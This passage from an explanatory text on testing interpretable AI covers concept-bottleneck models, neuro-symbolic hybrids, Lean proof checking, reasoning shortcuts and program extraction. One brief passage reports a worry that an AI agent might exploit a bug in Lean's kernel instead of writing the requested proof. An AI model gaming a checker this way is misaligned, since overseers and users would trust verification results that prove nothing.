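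The two columns use different sets of benchmarks. In the first, Steerling is about 11% below the average of the other models, which Madsen and colleagues describe as within about 10%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. In the second, after Steerling was trained to follow instructions, it is 26% below the average. The named and unnamed concepts also overlapped more after this training.

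### What readability costs

Steerling's results are evidence that a language model can have some readable structure without becoming much weaker. Guide Labs sells interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the scaling experiments are a reasonable test of it because they compare models with and without the concept module. The benchmark table is weaker evidence because Steerling used less compute and different training data than its competitors, so the 11% gap could overstate or understate how much the module weakens the model. The table also gives little indication of how Steerling compares with the best current systems, since all the competitors date from 2023 to early 2025.

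Steerling gives up little, but only its final step is readable. OpenAI's sparse models are meant to be readable throughout, and they need at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary models. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Additive models are also readable throughout and often lose little or no accuracy, but only where the inputs already have meanings. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore differs from one kind of model to another, and Steerling's figures cannot be used to estimate what a fully readable language model would require.

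A tester must also consider what the readable part leaves out. If Steerling gives biased advice about loans and a concept for ethnicity contributes strongly, the tester has found a likely cause and can suppress it. If no such concept contributes, the bias may still have come through an unnamed concept, the residual, or leakage into a concept with an unrelated name. The tester would then need to change the applicants' details and compare the answers, as with any other model.

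## Hybrids of neural perception and symbolic rules

A developer who cannot make a whole network readable can build a hybrid system, in which the network does only the work that nobody can write rules for, such as recognising a handwritten 7, and symbolic components do the rest. Researchers also call such systems neuro-symbolic, though *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) finds an "alphabet soup" of them and no generally accepted definition. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types by how the components fit together. A tester cares more about when the rules run and whether the network can bypass them. A system can use rules to draw conclusions from the network's output, to check that output, or only during training, to guide what the network learns.

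### Rules that reason about what a network perceives

Version B of the digit adder has this design. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives much the same system in two lines of code. One line declares the digit reader, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

The reader gives each of the ten digits a probability, p₁ for the first image and p₂ for the second. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a given sum:

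P(sum = 5) = p₁(0)·p₂(5) + p₁(1)·p₂(4) + … + p₁(5)·p₂(0) = Σ p₁(a)·p₂(5 − a), with a running from 0 to 5.

If the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 2 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 2 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2, then P(sum = 5) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The sums 4 and 6 have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.18.

The formula also lets the reader learn digits from sums alone. If the correct sum is 5, training adjusts the reader to raise that sum's probability above 0.74. A small increase in p₁(3) raises this probability by 0.8 times as much, because p₂(2) is 0.8, while the same increase in p₁(2) raises it by only 0.2 times as much. Gradient descent therefore pushes the reader towards reading the first image as a 3, although nobody has labelled that image.

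Manhaeve and colleagues compared this hybrid with a single network like Version A:

| Task | Training examples | Hybrid | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one-digit numbers | 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| | 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| | 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2% | 60.9% |
| | 1,500 | 87.2% | 1.3% |

The single network has to learn to add as well as to recognise the digits. The hybrid's advantage is largest when examples are scarce, although with 300 examples its accuracy varied widely between runs.

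The rule also makes the hybrid's behaviour easier to predict. An accuracy of 97.2% on one-digit sums implies that the reader gets about 98.6% of digits right, if errors are independent and never cancel out. Adding two two-digit numbers requires reading four digits, so the hybrid should get about 0.986⁴, or 94.5%, of those sums right. When Manhaeve and colleagues changed the rule to handle two-digit numbers without retraining the reader, the accuracy was 93.4%. No such forecast is possible for the single network, because it has no output for a sum such as 63.

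Testing all 100 pairs of digits proves the rule for adding one-digit numbers, but longer numbers need a rule for adding a single column, which takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. A tester can try all 200 cases of that rule, and a short proof by induction extends the result to numbers of any length. The neural network that reads the digits is opaque, so testers still have to check it on a sample of inputs.

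A correct rule cannot make up for errors by the network that reads the digits. If that network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. *A-NeSI* (2022) reports similar accuracies, 92% to 93%, for the better hybrids, and 0.81% for a network trained without the rule. Many of the 19,999 possible sums never appear in training, because the 60,000 training images of MNIST make only 7,500 pairs of four-digit numbers.

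Networks can learn the rule from enough training examples generated with it. *A-NeSI* trained a second network on artificial examples that the addition rule had labelled. For four-digit numbers, this network was almost as accurate as the rule. For 15-digit numbers, accuracy was about 76% with the rule itself but between 55% and 62% with the networks that imitated it.

Exact reasoning can take a lot of computing time. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible combinations of digits, and for rules in general, adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit is #P-hard. Column addition is easier because only the carry passes from one column to the next. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this with dynamic programming, which stores and reuses intermediate results. The system trained on 500-digit numbers in under eight hours,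 while every earlier method tested had exceeded a 24-hour limit by the time the numbers reached 100 digits. It got 37.8% of the 100-digit sums right and 6.0% of the 500-digit ones. Even 6% requires reading each digit correctly about 99.7% of the time, because each 500-digit sum depends on 1,000 images.

### A network proposes and a checker decides

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), its symbolic engine first derives everything that follows from the given facts. If the goal is not among the results, a language model adds a point to the diagram, the engine runs again, and the cycle repeats. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle where AB = AC, the model might add M, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three pairs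 of equal sides, so the engine can conclude that the angles are equal.

A bad suggestion wastes time, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the engine's rules are valid. Engineers can check those rules one at a time, without specifying what the language model should do or understanding how it works. As a test oracle, the engine is sound but not complete, so a statement it fails to prove may still be true.

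The neural part may even be unnecessary. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that replaces the language model with simple heuristics, such as adding midpoints and the intersections of lines and circles. It outperformed AlphaGeometry on a benchmark of 30 Olympiad problems, so the symbolic engine evidently accounts for much of its success.

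A checker can verify only the statement it receives. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) uses Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into the engine's formal language. If Gemini mistranslates a problem, the engine may find a valid proof of a different statement. Some problems can't be translated at all, because AlphaGeometry2's expanded language covers about 88% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026).

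Proof checkers for general mathematics, such as Lean, have the same limitation. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns readers to test AI-written code before trusting it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have concluded that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

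The checker is software too, and can have bugs. Lean's developers limit this risk by keeping the trusted part small, so that every proof must pass through a program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that few serious kernel bugs were found for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one of the two formally verified checkers that later accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

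Checking a proof can also be much faster than searching for one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker processed all 175,187 files of the original Lean proof in under 28 minutes. The design therefore suits any task where answers are hard to find but easy to judge. Digit reading is a poor fit, because a program that could reliably judge whether an image shows a 7 would already be able to read digits.

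### Rules that act only during training

A developer can also turn a rule into a penalty that training reduces. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines this penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule, treating each output as an independent random choice.

For example, a network might assign each photograph of a traffic light one probability for red and another for green. The rule is that a light is never both red and green. If the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.6, the probability of both is 0.54, so the rule holds with probability 0.46 and the penalty is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. Lowering the probability of green to 0.05 reduces the penalty to 0.05. The calculation does not use the light's true colour, so the developer can also apply it to unlabelled photographs.

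Logic Tensor Networks go further and make the logic itself a matter of degree. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) presents a language for writing rules about a network's outputs, in which each statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. A rule about all cases combines its truth values in the individual cases, u₁ to uₙ. A recent application to the monitoring of business processes, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), gives the formula

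truth of "for all" = 1 − ( ((1 − u₁)^p + … + (1 − uₙ)^p) / n )^(1/p).

With truth values of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the result is 0.8 for p = 1 and 0.6 for p = 2, so a larger p gives exceptions more weight. Training adjusts the network to raise the result.

Degrees of truth do not always follow ordinary logic. If "and" multiplies truth values, joining a statement with truth 0.5 to itself gives 0.25, although "it is raining and it is raining" should be as true as "it is raining". On one-digit sums, *A-NeSI* reports an average accuracy of 80.5% for Logic Tensor Networks, with a spread of 23 points between runs, and 97.2% for DeepProbLog, with a spread of half a point.

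The rules in this design are as clear as in the others, but the finished module is an ordinary opaque network. It can still give red 0.8 and green 0.7 for an unusual photograph. A tester can use the rule as an oracle on any number of unlabelled photographs, and the 3/n bound then gives an upper limit on how often the network breaks it. Formal verification may also prove that the network obeys the rule for some set of inputs.

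Developers who need a guarantee that the outputs obey the rule can enforce it at run time. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, mention PiShield, which adds a layer that makes the outputs satisfy the constraints for every input. With such a layer, the network would never report red and green together, though it could still report green for a red light.

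### Planning, driving and manufacturing

Route planning suits hybrids well because exact algorithms for it already exist. In one test, *A-NeSI* used maps from the computer game Warcraft. A network estimated the cost of crossing each tile, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computed the cheapest route. On maps of 12 by 12 tiles, the best hybrid found the cheapest route 99.0% of the time, compared with 23.0% for a network that predicted the route directly. On maps of 30 by 30 tiles, that network never succeeded. The same hybrid averaged 67.6%, but its results varied enormously between runs, and another hybrid with a different set-up reached 93.7%.

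*UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving system, built at the University of Texas at Austin, in which cars describe to one another what they can see. Each car uses two geometric rules to choose which others to listen to. The other car must be within 50 metres, and it must be heading towards the place where the listening car is going. A merging car would listen to a car 40 metres short of the merge point, but would ignore one that had already passed it.

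The chosen cars then send short descriptions with a confidence for each object. The receiving car keeps only the messages that improve its own view, which are those that score above zero. If it is 30% confident that there is a van behind a truck and a neighbour is 90% confident, the neighbour's message scores ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Finally, GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, makes the driving decision.

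| What the cars shared | Driving score | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.9% | none |
| Text from all cars, used without weighing confidence | 52.4% | 89 KB |
| Text from all cars, weighed by confidence | 78.8% | 89 KB |
| Text from chosen cars, weighed by confidence | 80.3% | 33 KB |
| The same, with camera images added | 69.5% | 33,600 KB |

*Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents its system's use of existing models without retraining as an advantage. Most of the improvement came from weighing the messages. The geometric rules added only 1.5 points, but they cut the data by 63%. A tester can check those rules by hand, but they don't protect against a bad decision, because an opaque model makes the final choice and no rule limits it. All the tests took place in a simulator, on four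 road layouts.

Manufacturers want explanations as well as accuracy because engineers have to decide whether to change a machine's settings. *Researchers develop explainable AI that can reason, decide and act*, from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, describes CIPHER, a system that combines machine learning with engineering knowledge and physical reasoning to identify production problems, explain their causes and recommend corrections.

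A project led by Penn State is still building its system and has published no results. *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published by the university in November 2026, describes plans to inspect welds at a Pennsylvania company and to rebalance assembly lines with General Motors. A neural network would spot a defect, such as porosity, in a picture of a weld. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named items, would then trace the defect to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast. A welder would decide whether to follow the advice. If the system works as planned, engineers will be able to check each link against welding standards, but they will still have to test the defect detector on labelled pictures.

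### The argument for hybrids

The case for preferring a hybrid to a single network rests on four premises:

1. The symbolic part has a specification.
2. The values that pass between the parts are named quantities, such as digits.
3. When the system fails, a tester can trace the fault to one part.
4. The hybrid performs well enough for the job.

If all four premises hold, a tester can establish more about the hybrid than about a network that does the same job. The premise about named quantities assumes that each quantity represents what its name suggests, which training on final answers alone does not guarantee.

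A critic may doubt that a realistic set of rules has a specification, even though addition does. XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment used in the 1980s to configure computer orders, grew to thousands of rules, which engineers had to keep rewriting as products changed. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, and two sensible rules may contradict each other in a combination that nobody considered.

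But as with the 17-million-line Lean proof, a program can check a set of rules too large for anyone to read in full. It can search for contradictions or prove that there are none. The program cannot establish whether the rules are right for the task. If the knowledge graph links porosity to the wrong machine setting, the system will consistently give bad advice.

Tracing faults in a hybrid system is hard because the system can fail even when neither part has made a mistake. For example, the digit reader might receive two smudged 1s and give each a probability of 0.4 of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. The correct sum, 2, then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A sum of 4 can come from a 1 and a 3, a 3 and a 1, or two 2s, with a total probability of 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.33. DeepProbLog's most likely answer would be 4, although the reader's best guess was right for both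 images and the addition rule is correct. A system that picked the most likely digits before adding them would have answered 2. But if the reader's probabilities are accurate, 4 is more likely than 2 to be correct for images like these, so it is unclear whether anything needs fixing.

The tester can at least find out how the wrong answer arose, because the probabilities are recorded. Replacing the reader with a stub that supplies the true digits would also show whether the rule works. Neither is possible with Version A. In UNCAP, the interaction between parts was less clear. Bhatt and colleagues found that adding images lowered the score by 10.8 points, but could only suggest that the model had confused the cameras' views. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, with the rules unchanged, also lowered the score, to 74.5%. Named quantities help a tester trace a fault only as far as the opaque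 part.

The most capable general AI systems are large language models, and nobody built them by writing rules for their tasks. This is the objection to the premise about performance. Hybrids did far better than the competing networks in the digit and route experiments, but those networks were small and the tasks had short, exact rules. No comparable rules exist for summarising a contract or comforting a patient.

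Advocates of hybrids can answer that the leading models now call tools, such as calculators and proof checkers, and that a model with a calculator is itself a hybrid. A tester can test the calculator separately and read each request to it in a log. But the model determines whether to use the calculator, what to enter and what to do with the result. If it enters 48 × 71 for a question about 48 × 17, the calculator will correctly return 3,408, and the user will get the wrong answer.

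The guarantee is much stronger when the model cannot bypass the symbolic part. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had autonomously solved nine of Paul Erdős's open problems, as Lean's project timeline records. Anyone who has checked that the formal statements match Erdős's questions can rely on such proofs without understanding the network that found them. For tasks without a formal statement, a tool-using model's final answer needs the same testing as any other network's output.

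## Hybrids that give right answers from wrong concepts

The argument for hybrids assumes that the quantities passing between the network and the rules represent the concepts they are named after. A programmer may name one of them `pedestrian`, but training usually rewards only the final answer, so the network may learn to use it for something else. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. Labels for every concept in every image would do much to solve it, but they are expensive, and developers often train hybrids without them.

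### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

A hybrid takes a reasoning shortcut if it gets its answers right while its concepts have the wrong meanings. In 2023 Emanuele Marconato and colleagues defined this as fitting the labels as well as any system could, with a network that does not report the true concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a version that is easier to calculate with. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if a network of the kind in use could learn it, α(g) differs from g for at least one g, and

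β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The newer definition also covers a network that identifies every training combination correctly but gets some other combination wrong. Under both definitions, the rule and the labels are correct. More examples of the same combinations do not help, because a shortcut fits all of them. A shortcut differs from leakage in a concept bottleneck, where a concept's value carries extra information alongside its intended meaning.

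### XOR and addition

Suppose each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The same digit reader handles both images and has learned to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

| True digits | Correct label | Digits reported | XOR of the reported digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
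| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gets every label right and every digit wrong. Two digits differ exactly when their opposites differ, so

(1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b.

Addition, by contrast, allows no shortcut if one reader r handles both images and the training data contain every pair of digits. Two images of a 3 have the label 6, so r(3) + r(3) = 6 and r(3) must be 3. The same argument works for every other digit.

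If the reader treated images of the same digit differently, for example by labelling half of the 3s as 2 and the other half as 4, two images from the same half would add up to 4 or 8 instead of 6. Version B of the digit adder is therefore safe from shortcuts, as long as its training pairs cover all the digits in this way and it fits every pair.

The guarantee disappears with fewer pairs. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A digit classifier can then read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data leaves the correct reading of all four digits as the only one that fits.

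### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a simplified driving system must stop its car if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light for every pedestrian and a pedestrian for every red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But when it stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation will be that the light was red.

The error becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network with other rules. Suppose they put it in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the road. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would not prevent this if the proof relied on the same network to identify pedestrians.

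*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another way to satisfy a rule without learning its concepts. A network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never predicting a pedestrian. This is a particular risk when developers have few labels and use the rule as a training penalty.

Wrong concepts don't matter to a user who needs only the answers, as long as the rule and the kind of data stay the same. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts do not make such systems unusable. However, shortcuts remove two of the main reasons for building a hybrid, which are to have concepts that people can read and reuse elsewhere.

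### Counting the shortcuts

The XOR task is small enough to count the shortcuts by hand. Suppose the network sees both images at once. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0, so the network can report either pair as itself or as the other and still give the right label. That allows four combinations. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have the label 1, also allow four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network instead reads each image separately with one shared reader, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1.

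If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, a network that processes the whole input at once can map them among themselves in M^M ways and still get the label right. Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean stop, so the driving rule allows 3³ = 27 maps, 26 of which are shortcuts. In one-digit addition, ten pairs add up to 9, so this label alone allows ten billion maps.

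MNIST-EvenOdd, a deliberately restricted digit task, shows how the count works with a shared reader. Its training data contain only eight sums:

The sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9.

If the reader reports the digit t for a 0, it must report 6 − t for a 6 to get 0 + 6 right. The other even sums then require 4 + t for a 4, 8 − t for an 8 and 2 + t for a 2. These are all digits only if t is between 0 and 5, which leaves six possibilities. The odd digits also leave six possibilities, so 6 × 6 = 36 readers fit the data, and 35 of them are shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues found the same number with a program that searches for every reading consistent with the rules.

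Here is how two of the shortcuts compare with the correct reader:

| Reader | Digits right | Training sums right | Sums of an even and an odd digit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 25 of 25 |
| Adds 5 to digits below 5, subtracts 5 from the rest | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 13 of 25 |
| Reports 3 for 0, 1, 5 and 6; 5 for 2, 3, 7 and 8; 7 for 4 and 9 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 25 |

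A tester who draws new images from the same eight sums will find nothing wrong with any of these readers. The faults appear only with other pairs of digits. For example, for 0 + 2, the reader that shifts digits by 5 leads to the answer 12, and the one that merges digits leads to 8.

### Symmetries of the rules

Takemura and colleagues trace many shortcuts to symmetries. A symmetry renames the concepts so that every reading allowed by the rules becomes another allowed reading. Swapping 0 and 1 is a symmetry of XOR. Renaming the digits in a sudoku grid doesn't change whether the grid is valid, so a network that learns only from whether 4 × 4 grids are valid can rename the four digits in any of 24 ways.

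Looking for symmetries by swapping only two concepts at a time can miss some. Suppose the rules say only that the second symbol comes one step after the first, and the third one step after the second, on a dial with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but moving all three round the dial gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and both fit the rules. Labelling one symbol settles the other two.

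Only one shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd, the shift by 5, gives each digit a different name. The other 34 merge digits, so a search limited to renamings would miss them. Even and odd digits never appear together in a sum, so labelling an even digit does not help identify the odd ones. Takemura and colleagues' repair program therefore had to fix two digits to remove the shortcuts.

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. In practice the program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, a limit that both driving tasks reached. For these tasks the program used only two to eight invented examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

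The definition of symmetry also applies one renaming to every concept, which makes no sense if some are colours and others are shapes, as Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*. Padding the lists of values to equal length does not solve this. On a benchmark of rendered objects, 90.91% of pairs of solutions had no symmetry connecting them in the padded version, compared with 0% when each concept had its own renaming.

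### What trained systems learn

A count shows which shortcuts are possible, but training might still find the correct reader. On MNIST-EvenOdd it usually does not. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how many digits three kinds of hybrid identified correctly:

| Hybrid | Trained on sums only | Network first trained on a few labelled images and altered copies | With prototypes |
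|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% |
| Semantic loss | 8% | 52% | 98% |

Guessing at random would get about 10% right. DeepProbLog also left about 67% of the digits unused on average, so it typically reported only about three of the ten, like the last reader in the earlier table. The same program read about 98.6% of digits correctly when it learned from ordinary sums. The rule of addition was the same in both cases, and the difference came from the selection of training pairs.

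Wrong concepts behind right answers can be rare when the training data are more complete. Xu trained hybrids on several digit-arithmetic tasks, ten times each, and found 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations. All 94 were multiplications with the answer 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the label gives no information about it. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had this role instead of 0, all the cases involved 7.

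Many of these were probably ordinary misreadings that did not affect the answer. Xu estimated that if the networks made errors independently, at their own error rates, there would be 6.2 such cases per run, but 9.4 were observed. The excess suggests that training leaves more mistakes uncorrected when they do not change the rule's output.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Concept labels.** The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. In the worst case this means labelling every combination, because a flexible network can learn the labelled ones and still get the others wrong. Partial labelling gives uneven results. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all the 4s and 9s in MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits, which penalises both missed and false reports, was only 1%. The other two hybrids scored 12% and 22%. By the count above, those labels should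 be enough to determine every digit, but the count covers only readers that fit the data perfectly, and training may produce one that does not. Adding a term that rewards the use of many different digits raised DeepProbLog to 96% and Logic Tensor Networks to 98%, but semantic loss reached only 31%.

The last column of the table shows the results of using prototypes, which need fewer labels. The network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that an image shows a concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the image's vector and the concept's prototype. If d² is 1 for the digit 3 and 3 for the digit 8, and no other prototype is near, the image has a probability of about 88% of being a 3. One labelled image per digit was enough to get the results in the table.

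In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) combined prototypes with a search through readings that fit the rules. Their method identified 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. On sudoku grids the figures were 99% and 32%. They treat a gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy as the main sign of a shortcut.

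Prototypes work best when images of the same concept look alike and every concept has an example. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's F1 score was 94% with all concepts labelled, 65% with one left out and 42% with two left out. The results for real driving scenes are much weaker. After Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 dashcam images, the score rose from 8% to 16%, which is still too low to trust in a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

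Training on a second task can rule out wrong readings of the digits that the first task allows. Marconato and colleagues consider training the network on the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and also having it predict whether the first digit is larger. This rules out the earlier shortcut, which reads 3 and 2 as 1 and 4. But a network that reads the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 4 and 1 still gets both tasks right. They suggest replacing the comparison with the product, but their claim that only the correct reading then gets both tasks right is mistaken, since swapping 4 and 5 leaves the sum at 9 and the product at 20. Using all three tasks works, because the sum and product determine the two digits and the comparison determines their order. However, each task needs its own labels, and there is no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

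Developers can sometimes add a rule instead. If they add the rule that a light is never red and green together, the driving system can no longer report a pedestrian beside a green light as a red light. They can't do this for addition, because any change to the rule would make it a different operation.

Restricting the network to read each object separately requires no labels and can remove a huge number of shortcuts. It cuts the number for XOR from 15 to one and, with complete data, removes all the shortcuts for addition. This is easy when the digits are in two separate images. In a street scene, a program first has to find the pedestrians and traffic lights, and it can make mistakes.

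**Uncertainty about concepts.** If a shortcut cannot be removed, the system can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a system should spread its probability evenly over the readings that cannot be distinguished using the data. For a 1 and a 0 with the XOR label 1, it should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 50% each.

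Most hybrids cannot do this, because they treat the concepts as independent. If each digit has a 50% chance of being a 1, then (0, 0) and (1, 1) get 25% each, and the probability of the correct label falls to 50%. Training therefore pushes the system to commit to one reading without evidence for it. A method called bears avoids this by training several networks and rewarding them for finding different readings. Averaging their outputs gives high confidence for concepts on which they agree, such as a green light, and low confidence for pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough. The method does not correct any concept, but it shows developers which ones are worth labelling.

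### Testing the concepts

A tester cannot use end-to-end accuracy to certify the values that pass between a network and its rules, because a hybrid can give perfect answers while its reader gets every digit wrong. The concepts need their own tests, with concept labels as the oracle. A few labelled images can be enough if the fault is systematic. A reader that swaps 0 and 1 fails on the first labelled image, and one image of each digit exposes either of the faulty readers in the table. Showing that ordinary misreadings are rare takes more images, because the 3/n bound applies to concepts as well as answers.

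Test images for the driving system should include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, since a picture with both cannot reveal a swap. If the network sees the whole scene at once, the tester also needs images with unusual combinations, because the network may report a concept correctly in some scenes and not in others. Replacing the rule can also expose a swap. With addition in place of XOR, the swapped reader gives 2 for two 0s, which is obviously wrong.

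A tester without concept labels can train several copies of the system and compare the concepts they predict. If all the copies give accurate answers but disagree about the concepts, the task probably has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the task has no shortcuts, because all the copies may have learned the same one.

The fix for a faulty reader depends on the pattern of its errors. If it shifts every digit by 5, an engineer can correct it by renaming its outputs. If it reports 3 for 0, 1, 5 and 6, the output passed to the rules no longer distinguishes those digits, and the network needs retraining.

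## Turning learned behaviour into readable programs

A hybrid still depends on a network that nobody can read. Some researchers therefore try to replace the network, or part of it, with ordinary code. They may write code that imitates a trained network, recover code from the network's weights, or have an AI write code without training a network. If the code is short enough to follow, an engineer can read it and test it like any other component. If it is meant to describe a network, the engineer also needs to know how closely it matches that network.

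### Imitating a controller with a decision tree

In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method for turning a neural network controller into a decision tree. A tree fitted only to records of the network's behaviour makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations the records don't cover. VIPER therefore puts the current tree in control, collects the situations that result, and labels each one with the action the network would have taken. It then fits a new tree to all the examples so far. After repeating this for many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

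VIPER also concentrates on the decisions that matter most. The network estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the reward it can expect afterwards, and VIPER samples each situation in proportion to

weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action.

Suppose a network playing the video game Pong assigns its three moves values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 while the ball is far away, and 10, 2 and 0 when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The weight is the gap between the highest and lowest values, 0.2 in the first situation and 10 in the second, so the second counts fifty times as much. The few questions in a small decision tree therefore go to situations where a mistake would lose the point.

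For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. Each leaf of the tree covers a region with simple boundaries, such as "the ball is less than 5 units from the left wall", and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so a solver could check every case. The solver first found a starting position from which the tree missed the ball. Once the researchers had dealt with that case, they proved that the tree never loses. They also proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

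These proofs apply to the trees, not the networks they imitate, which doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network. However, the trees were readable partly because their inputs were named quantities, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than raw pixels.

### Extracting programs from transformers

RASP, introduced in 2021, is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Its operations compare positions in a text, gather information from the positions that match, and transform the result at each position separately.

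Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover such programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first prove that a program in their version of RASP can compute exactly the same outputs as a GPT-2-style transformer, assuming that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, behaves like a fixed linear operation. The exact program needs a variable for every path information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For one four-layer model, it had 16,201,616 lines.

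They then shorten the program by removing parts that hardly affect the outputs and replacing tables of learned numbers with named operations where possible. For the four-layer model, whose task was to find the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16 million lines to three. The shortened program works out how often each character occurs and picks the most common one.

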